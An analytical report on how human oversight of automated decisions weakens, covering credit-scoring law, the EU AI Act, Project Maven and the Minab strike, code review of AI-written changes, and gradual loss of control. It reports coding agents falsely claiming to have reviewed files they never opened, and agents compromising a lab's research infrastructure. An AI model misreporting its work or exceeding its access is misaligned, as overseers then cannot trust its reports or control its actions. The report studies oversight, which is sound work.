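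*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the Act is ambiguous and encourages token human involvement. Organisations have a reason to claim that a person took part in a decision, because the safeguards then don't apply. But the reason is weaker than in the EU, where the same claim can let them avoid a prohibition.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets ministers specify what does and doesn't count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives more detail in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. The ICO wants this for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. It also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

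Under this guidance, the number of human decisions depends on how many applications the bank employee properly considered, not on her 99% agreement. If she considered all 1,000, every decision was human, but if she considered only 400, the other 600 were automated. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, the ICO expected to publish final guidance later in 2026, before a statutory code of practice.

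The draft says that a system that only applies a rule set by a person, such as a list of accepted payment cards, isn't making its own decision. A British insurer with a list like Cigna's might argue that this covers its system.

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision doesn't meet that definition even if its reviewer approves everything unread.

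### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that score people's creditworthiness, to be designed so that people can oversee them. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and disregard that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

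These duties don't apply yet. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that will apply the rules.

Awareness of automation bias probably won't reduce it much by itself. In the flight simulation described earlier, students knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act focuses on AI providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn users about over-reliance, but it doesn't control context such as the employee's targets, which the bank sets.

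They argue that a system can comply with Article 14 and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank could buy a compliant system and warn its staff about automation bias, and the score could still determine the outcome of nearly every application.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to a European Commission proposal to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reported that a draft compromise among EU governments appeared to have dropped the change.

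### Whether to keep requiring a person

Requiring human oversight could make matters worse if people can't do it well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents and argued that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Reviewers often accept bad recommendations, and when they override an algorithm, they tend to make things worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

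Green's second objection is that the requirement makes faulty systems acceptable. Officials who would otherwise have to defend an algorithm's errors can promise that a person will catch them. When errors get through, the blame falls on a frontline worker who had little say in how the system was designed or used. A rule against "solely" automated decisions can even encourage agencies to add a superficial reviewer so that the rule doesn't apply.

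He also doesn't think that demanding more disagreement would help. Some regulators' guidance has treated constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. If the bank responded by telling its employee to depart from the score in 5% of the 1,000 cases, she would have to reverse 50 decisions. Only ten of the scores are wrong, so at least 40 of her reversals would be mistakes.

Even so, there is a good case for keeping the requirement, because it gives people something to enforce. Cigna's patients could challenge 1.2-second reviews because their plans and Californian law had promised them a clinician's decision. A person can also respond to facts that a score leaves out, and some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its mistakes.

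Under Green's proposal, an agency could still have a person make each decision, but it would first have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. His warning about false reassurance is plausible, but his survey can't show how many faulty systems governments would have rejected if nobody had promised a reviewer. Requiring human oversight does the most harm where officials treat the reviewer's presence as enough evidence of safety, and his proposal would prevent that.

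### Whether the law would notice gradual drift

In the earlier example of the bank employee, ten of every 1,000 scores are wrong, all of them too low. She catches eight of these in her first year, but by her third she reads less and catches three. Her agreement with the score rises only from 99.2% to 99.7%. If 100 of every 1,000 scores are low, the share of low scores that lead to refusal rises from 92% to 97%.

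The SCHUFA test would barely detect this change, because it measures how strongly the outcome depends on the score. A court might treat the score as decisive in both years, or only in the third, but it would struggle to say when the law began to apply. The test works best once nearly everyone follows the score, as the Wiesbaden court found banks did.

The ICO's draft test could in principle catch drift much sooner, because the first application that the employee approves unread already lacks meaningful human involvement. But that application is hard to find, because it may be logged as reviewed and she may not remember approving it unread.

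Complaints are too slow to fill the gap. OQ waited more than five years for the CJEU's answer, and her case then had to go back to the court in Wiesbaden. Regulators don't have to wait for complaints, because the CJEU held that Article 22's prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

In March 2026 the ICO published a report on automated decisions in recruitment, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from that May, mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Some of them may have come to rely on their tools gradually, while others may have relied on them from the start.

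These rules don't cover much of the drift in coding agents and cloud accounts. Article 22 and its British replacement cover decisions that significantly affect individuals, and Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. They usually don't apply when a developer stops reading an agent's commands.

Where the rules do apply, an organisation could detect drift by planting the same number of wrong scores each year and counting how many its reviewers catch. The share caught by the bank employee would fall from about 80% to 30%, while her agreement rate would hardly change. Neither version of the GDPR's rule requires such a test, and Article 14 requires only that reviewers be able to intervene.

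## Project Maven, from pilot to standing military system

The US military's Project Maven has left a fuller record of who decided what than the scoring systems of banks and insurers, which rarely publish the documents that brought those systems into use. Maven started in 2017 as an effort to label objects in drone footage. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people were using the software that grew out of it, and that software had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran.

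### From drone footage to strike planning

Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, created the project on 26 April 2017 with a short memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He wanted software that would detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against ISIS and alert analysts to them. The Department of Defense said the project would focus first on 38 classes of objects, and that millions of hours of video were increasingly overwhelming its workforce. Breaking Defense (2017) told readers that this was not "an AI with its finger on the launch button". The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its tools were soon in use against ISIS.

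Maven was itself a remedy for analysts' fatigue. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that analysts who stared at screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things.

Google supplied some of the early image-recognition software. In June 2018, after thousands of employees had signed a protest letter, the company told staff that it would not renew its contract when it expired the following year. The Pentagon continued the project, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, later supplied the Maven Smart System, which combines many military data feeds on one map. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how the system evolved from identifying objects to tracking targets and recommending available weapons. The system can cut the time between detecting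 a target and firing on it from hours to minutes or less.

In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a programme of record by the end of September. That status brings a dedicated line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the defense analyst Virginia Burger calls it "as permanent a position as a program can get within the DOD". (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.)

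| Date | New function | New users | Who approved it, and in what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Detecting and classifying objects in drone video | Analysts in the campaign against ISIS | Work, by memo |
| June 2018 | None | None (Google withdraws) | Google, by declining to renew its contract |
| 2022–2023 | None reported, but several offices divide the work | Part becomes a programme of record at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | The Pentagon, with no official named in the reports |
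| Gradually, by 2026 | Tracking targets, recommending weapons, planning strikes | Military planners | No public approval identified |
| May 2024 | Wider use of the Maven Smart System | Thousands of people at five combatant commands | Defense Department, by a five-year contract worth up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | None announced | Room for expected demand | Defense Department, by raising the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion |
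| By March 2026 | None announced | Every combatant command | No separate public approval identified |
| 9 March 2026 | Permanent status | The whole department | Feinberg, by memo |
| By September 2026 | Logistics, readiness and budgeting | Over 100,000 people, up from about 50,000 in January | Officials describe the growth, but no approval for each use is public |

### Decisions and changes in use

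Robert Work decided to start the project and Steve Feinberg decided to make it permanent, both in writing. The contract decisions of 2024 and 2025 were also explicit, but the reports attribute them to the department rather than to a person.

The decision that took Maven from spotting objects to proposing how to strike them is harder to find. Work's memo doesn't cover it, because he planned to extend the technology to "other defense intelligence mission areas" and choosing a weapon isn't intelligence work. Someone may have approved the change in a classified document, and the contracts presumably specified what Palantir would deliver. But without a public record of approval, outsiders can't check who considered the risks, or when.

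The spread to new users seems to have followed demand. The 2024 contract extended the system to five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Every command was using it by the time Feinberg wrote his memo, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the user numbers reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) and said people sign up as quickly as they can once they see what the system does. Stanley said the troops who receive the Pentagon's algorithms then "reconstruct" the process to improve it. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports the newer uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting, which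 are far less dangerous than targeting.

The AI models in the system have also changed. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran in Maven when the Iran war began. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that a government court brief revealed the use of another model, Grok, in operations against Iran. A contract for "Maven" can therefore stay in force while the models doing part of the work change.

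### How pilots become permanent

A team that starts a pilot usually still has its old way of working, so it can compare the new tool with it. That comparison gets harder as the organisation trains new staff on the tool, connects other systems to it, and moves people who did the old work to other jobs. Nobody maintains the old process, because maintaining two costs more than maintaining one.

Suppose analysts working by hand find 80 of every 100 vehicles in some footage, while a new tool finds 75. After two months, reviewers would favour ending the trial. Three years later, the best analysts have left, and those who remain would find only 50 without the tool. The tool still finds 75, so it now looks indispensable. The organisation would by then be right to keep it, even though adopting it made the work worse.

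An end date would force someone to compare the tool with the old process while the old process still works. A failure criterion, such as "stop if the tool finds fewer vehicles than the analysts do", would settle in advance what result ends the trial. Without one, people can easily treat a bad result as a reason to improve the tool. Keeping a few analysts on the old method would also keep the comparison possible, though it would take staff time.

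A pilot can also become permanent because it works. Lock-in and success look alike from outside, since in both cases the number of users grows and nobody seriously proposes stopping. The difference is whether people would still choose the tool if the old process were in good condition.

### How well Maven fits

Maven partly fits this account. Robert Work required his first monthly update within five days but set no deadline for the project itself. He made its extension depend on "successful" 90-day sprints without defining success or saying what would end the effort. He did arrange supervision by a steering group that included the department's lawyers. He also announced from the start that the technology would spread to other intelligence work, so its early growth was planned.

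The old process has at least partly gone. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. Feinberg's memo also suggests dependence, because officials are to adjust the transfer timetable if any step would harm delivery of the system to troops. One of those steps is moving responsibility for authorising the system from one office to another, so keeping Maven running takes priority over finishing its new oversight arrangements on time. None of this shows that US forces have lost the ability to plan strikes without Maven.

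Training doesn't fit the account, because it came after Maven had grown. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that formal training was missing because Maven wasn't a programme of record. She thinks it spread so fast because it had "very little structure", and that people use it because they like it. In her view, permanence should bring the training and maintenance the pilot lacked. Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. Making a pilot permanent can therefore strengthen supervision, if the promised testing takes place and somebody can still act on a bad result.

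The timing gives some reason for doubt. Feinberg signed his memo nine days after US forces hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than a hundred children. According to Egypt Independent, investigators' findings about the strike did not reach US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, until April. The Pentagon may have settled on the new status months earlier, and Burger had expected it because the contracts were growing. But a system with a failure criterion would normally have had to wait for such an inquiry before gaining that status. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* describes the memo as locking in long-term use.

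Officials also tend to measure Maven's success by its pace. Stanley cited the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days as an example of "using AI at scale". A count of targets would rise even if reviewers became less careful, so it can't show whether the system works well. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory.

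### Recommending a target and ordering a strike

Authority to recommend a target differs from authority to strike it, and Maven clearly has a role in recommending. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can suggest possible targets, help staff rank them and match them with munitions. Claude's reported role was narrower: Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

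There is no public evidence that Maven has authority to order a strike. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wants to remove people from that decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). His statement is therefore better evidence of how the process is supposed to work than of what happened that day, and he has an interest in the answer. David Petraeus, a retired general, was stating a belief, not a finding, when he said in October that a human had made the final call at Minab.

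The two kinds of authority are now close together in the software. In his March demonstration, Stanley showed how a user can mark a detection, choose among proposed courses of action and then "action" the target, all in one system. A person still makes the choice. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the military started targeting directly from Maven instead of having people review the targets it produces. The official also said viewers of the demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

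Even when a person orders every strike, the software can have real authority over some of them if that person, like Cigna's doctors, lacks the time or information to reject its recommendations.

### How long reviewers have

O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't measure how long a person spent on each target, because many people review targets at once and can start days before the attack.

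If 100 reviewers had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked eight hours each, they would have had 48 minutes per target. With 20 reviewers, they would have had less than ten. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of reviewers, their hours or how many targets they rejected, so both figures could be far off.

Former officials told Albergotti that the military selects fixed sites well in advance, from a list it has built over decades and that its lawyers examine. Reviewers would then look at the targets again at some point in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, though this account doesn't include how long that review lasts. The workload also grew just before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the preceding weeks the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets, each with reams of intelligence, some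 of it years old.

Feldstein calls the time available for review "exceedingly small", but gives no figure. An official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. If those processes are data gathering and paperwork, the time saved could give reviewers longer on each target, unless commanders use it to strike more targets. The first day's pace suggests that at least some of it went into more strikes, but nobody outside the military can say how much.

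### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the war's first day, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the same compound. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the basic error was that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed.

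People disagree about why nobody caught that error before the missile strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts who had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images and overlooked public information about the school. They thought AI probably would not have made this mistake, since an internet search would have found the school. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for the software check that compares old and new images.

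Later reports attributed a larger role in the Minab strike to AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and stale satellite images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

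According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources also said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to verify the old intelligence again, and that they had ignored the warnings for "expediency". The summary doesn't name the platform, so it may not have been Maven. The word "expediency" suggests that users knew about the check and chose to skip it to save time, rather than missing it through approval fatigue.

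These accounts could all be true. Analysts may have left an old entry on the list, Maven may have recommended it, and reviewers may have skipped the check that would have caught it. Palantir could then say its software worked as designed, and investigators could still say people relied on it too much. But this is only one way to reconcile the reports. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had yet to accept blame directly, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

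The case also can't show that people would have done better without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies current procedures can make the same error faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides, and says militaries rarely ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm.

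Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks could catch errors like the one at Minab, where comparing satellite images might have revealed the school. But AI systems then help to check targets as well as suggest them. If both steps use the same outdated record, the second system will repeat the first system's error, and a hurried reviewer may take the matching results as confirmation.

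## Code review when agents write most of the code

Software teams keep detailed records of who checked what, so it is easier to see in software than in the military how human review changes when AI systems produce more of the work.

Programmers usually work on their own copy of a project. When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared version. The request shows every line added or removed. In code review, a colleague reads those lines, may ask for corrections, and approves the request. Someone then merges it, and the change becomes part of the product.

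Unlike a permission prompt, code review comes after the agent has finished, so the reviewer can see the whole change, run it and take a day to consider it. She may spot a bad design that no single command would have revealed, but she is too late to stop what the agent did along the way. If it sent a password to a stranger while fixing a bug, the pull request might contain only a correct bug fix. People seem uneasy about leaving every check to the end. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation afterwards.

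### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

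Developers reached the target in the tenth month, though AI tools may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate of the tools' effect on output was a factor of about 1.5. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
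|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because more developers were also submitting work. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many requests to handle.

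For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 by the end. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, reviewers commented on 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. People were therefore doing more careful reviewing in total, but most of the additional pull requests got no comments from them. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these records can't show how many people had stopped reading.

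Human review seems to have declined because reviewers were short of time, not because they trusted AI-written code more than their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments from people, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Human review declined for both kinds.

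Careful review also became slower. Before volume rose sharply, about one in ten pull requests with a commented human review took more than 63 hours from the first change to the merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across the company recovered, mainly because fewer requests went through careful review. Late in the study, the company also began to allow some requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

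That last step was a policy, but the shift to AI review had begun earlier, soon after an order about output. The company tracked the extra pull requests but not the change in who was checking them. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may skip a human reviewer.

### What AI reviewers add

An AI reviewer can comment on every pull request within minutes without having read all the code. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents, some with planted defects. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted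 defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

These jobs were larger than a typical pull request, so the failure rate in everyday code review may be lower. Still, a company that counts AI reviews could have the same problem as one that counts signatures. AI reviews may also save people little time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* found that a pull request reviewed by GitHub's Copilot was only about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment than one without a Copilot review.

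 Even that small difference in the 2026 study may partly reflect which changes people sent to Copilot.

### What a revert rate can miss

Developers can undo a merged change that causes trouble by opening another pull request, called a revert. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it does make a large increase in obviously broken code unlikely.

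But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the code. A security hole may cause no trouble until an attacker finds it, and code that works today may be so tangled that the next change takes twice as long. If people examine less code, they may find fewer faults, which would keep the revert rate low.

Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Among developers using AI, bug-fix pull requests grew about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that developers fixed more bugs in the week after merging AI-written code, but these developers also added more features, by almost the same margin, so they may just have been busier.

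### Faster merges in open-source projects

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with AI agents against ones that people wrote without them, in the same open-source projects over the same period. Of the merged requests co-written with AI, 79% had received no comment or review from any person except the submitter, compared with 20% of human-only requests.

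The gap was widest for contributors with no earlier code in the project, whose work normally gets the most scrutiny. Their AI-assisted requests took about four hours to merge on average, compared with 3.7 days for human-only requests from similar contributors.

Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI for easier tasks, but didn't test this. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on whether a request was merged. Gao and colleagues measured people's earlier contributions just before each project's first AI-assisted request, so somebody who joined later and became a leading developer would still count as a newcomer, and might be merging their own work.

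The submitter may also have read the agent's code carefully before proposing it, which these figures don't measure. When an agent's own account submitted the requests, by contrast, people commented on or reviewed 98% of those they merged, and they merged only 55% of those they closed.

Other studies complicate the finding about comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones. Software writes many such comments. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, and about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. People took part in 42% of the recorded reviews of agents' pull requests and 47% for human ones, a much smaller gap than Gao and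 colleagues found.

### Agents that help build their successors

At AI companies, the code under review may train, test or monitor the next generation of models. A fault that reviewers miss could therefore affect the models that later write this kind of code.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so a session could count as a success even if it contained a fault that both Claude and the user had missed.

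OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) put agent work in the company's research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Agents still needed help with longer tasks. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

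| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are more informative than a count of interventions because an agent that fails without help doesn't raise them, but they still depend on recognising success correctly. Estimated success was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring is a form of supervision, so researchers are handing agents some of the checking as well as the building.

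Outsiders disagree about how much agents speed up the research overall. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have had reason to buy more computing power for experiments.

### Delegating work and delegating decisions

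An agent can do most of the work on a project while people make the important decisions. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They used that authority in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment.

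OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a one-sentence decision can take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that in a typical Claude Code session, people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. In research, these two kinds of decision can be hard to separate. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to test whether a new training method makes a model more honest. The agent picks the questions, discards runs that look broken and writes a summary, and the researcher adopts the method because the summary is favourable. The agent's choices may have determined her decision, and she would have to examine the finished work to find out.

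Researchers may also be getting fewer second opinions from colleagues. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' help sessions for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents now do much of this troubleshooting, which saves time but means that fewer people outside a project see its problems.

### Better work or weaker checking

People may intervene less because agents make fewer mistakes, or because they can no longer keep up with what agents produce. Anthropic's own figures can illustrate both. Suppose, for simplicity, that every intervention corrects one fault, and that people caught 90% of faults in August:

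| | Faults per session | Share caught | Interventions | Faults missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| August | 6.0 | 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| December, if the work improved | 3.7 | 90% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| December, if checking weakened | 6.0 | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Both December rows have the same number of interventions, but people miss about seven times as many faults in the last row. Many real interventions add information rather than correct a fault, so the actual numbers would differ.

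The doubled success rate on hard tasks suggests that the work improved. The software company's records suggest that reviewers couldn't keep up, since the number of commented reviews per reviewer hardly changed while the workload doubled. Both could be true, because agents may make fewer mistakes per change but produce so many more changes that reviewers miss more faults in total.

Anthropic found that people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks its business customers ran, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The harder tasks may also come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

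A company could tell the two explanations apart by adding known faults to a random sample of finished pull requests, blocking those requests from release, and measuring what share of the faults its reviewers catch. If the share stays near 90% while interventions fall, the agents' work has probably improved. If it drops towards 55%, the reviewers are missing more. The planted faults would have to be about as hard to spot as agents' real mistakes, so the company could reuse ones that had previously reached customers.

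It could also ask experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of merged changes with plenty of time, which would show how many real faults reviewers were missing. To test whether workload is the cause, it could halve the queue for some randomly chosen reviewers and see whether they catch more faults.

AI reviewers should also be tested with planted faults, both alone and alongside people. At an AI company, these faults should include flawed research results as well as flawed code. One could be a safety test that every model passes regardless of its behavior, since staff might rely on the result when deciding whether to release a model.

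## Whether small grants can add up to a loss of human control

When reviewers at one software company stop reading agents' code, the company loses some control over its products. Some researchers think small transfers of authority like this could add up across a society until people can no longer direct its most important institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls this "gradual loss of control". It describes smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, without anyone intending it or any single AI system being responsible.

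### The argument in five premises

1. People grant AI systems permissions faster than they withdraw them.
2. People who review AI systems' actions and recommendations stop filtering out the bad ones.
3. The authority that people grant separately ends up with systems that act alike or act together.
4. People come to depend on these systems, so taking authority back becomes costly.
5. All this happens in important domains, such as finance, government and defence, before people react.

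If all five are true, people could lose control over decisions that affect everyone, although nobody ever decided to give it up.

Small grants of authority can add up to a loss of human control only if people come to depend on the systems, because otherwise they could take the authority back once they noticed a problem. The grants must also accumulate faster than people react. Surplus permissions and failed review don't both have to occur, because either can give a system authority by itself. One ministry can lose control of its own decisions to a single system, but thousands of separate grants add up to a loss across society only if the systems act alike or together.

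This affects how likely the conclusion is. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true. If the conclusion needed all five, its probability would be about 33%. If it needed only one of the two premises about surplus permissions and failed review, along with the other three, its probability would be about 49%. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) makes a similar point in reply to critics who thought that an AI catastrophe required a long chain of events. It argues that there are several possible routes to catastrophe, so blocking one of them isn't enough.

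### Outcomes that nobody would have voted for

In the 1950s, Ithaca, New York, had a passenger train that ran in all weathers. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. Each traveller who drove on a sunny day assumed that the train would still be there when it snowed. The railway closed the line in May 1959 because it earned too little, and commuters were dismayed. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article of that name, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. If 100 customers each make the same small choice, together they can bring about a large outcome that they would have voted against.

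Firms that delegate decisions to AI systems could end up in the same position. Suppose 1,000 firms all trade with one another. Delegating saves a firm $1 million but, because of these trade links, adds $2,000 to every firm's expected losses, including its own. A firm that delegates alone gains $998,000. If all 1,000 delegate, each saves $1 million but takes on $2 million in expected losses. Each firm has a reason to delegate, even though every firm would be $1 million better off if none did.

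Kahn's example fits less well with authority that nobody decided to hand over. The passengers never chose to lose their train, but the railway knowingly chose to close the line. A company that sells an AI system can be in the railway's position, as Anthropic was when it changed Claude Code's default for everyone at once. The public or a regulator can at least put the large question to such a company.

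### How an exception becomes normal

People may also stop seeing a risk they once took seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying the space shuttle although engineers knew hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The seals failed in January 1986, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for its decisions, although she had expected to find managers who broke the rules.

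Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. *System Effects* explains that when a first decision leads to no obvious failure, it sets a precedent that later decisions build on. Because the shuttle kept coming back, engineers came to accept damage they had at first considered abnormal. NASA held a formal review before each flight that was open to all and meant to be adversarial. But the reviewers depended on the project teams for their information, and they approved the growing acceptance of damage instead of stopping it.

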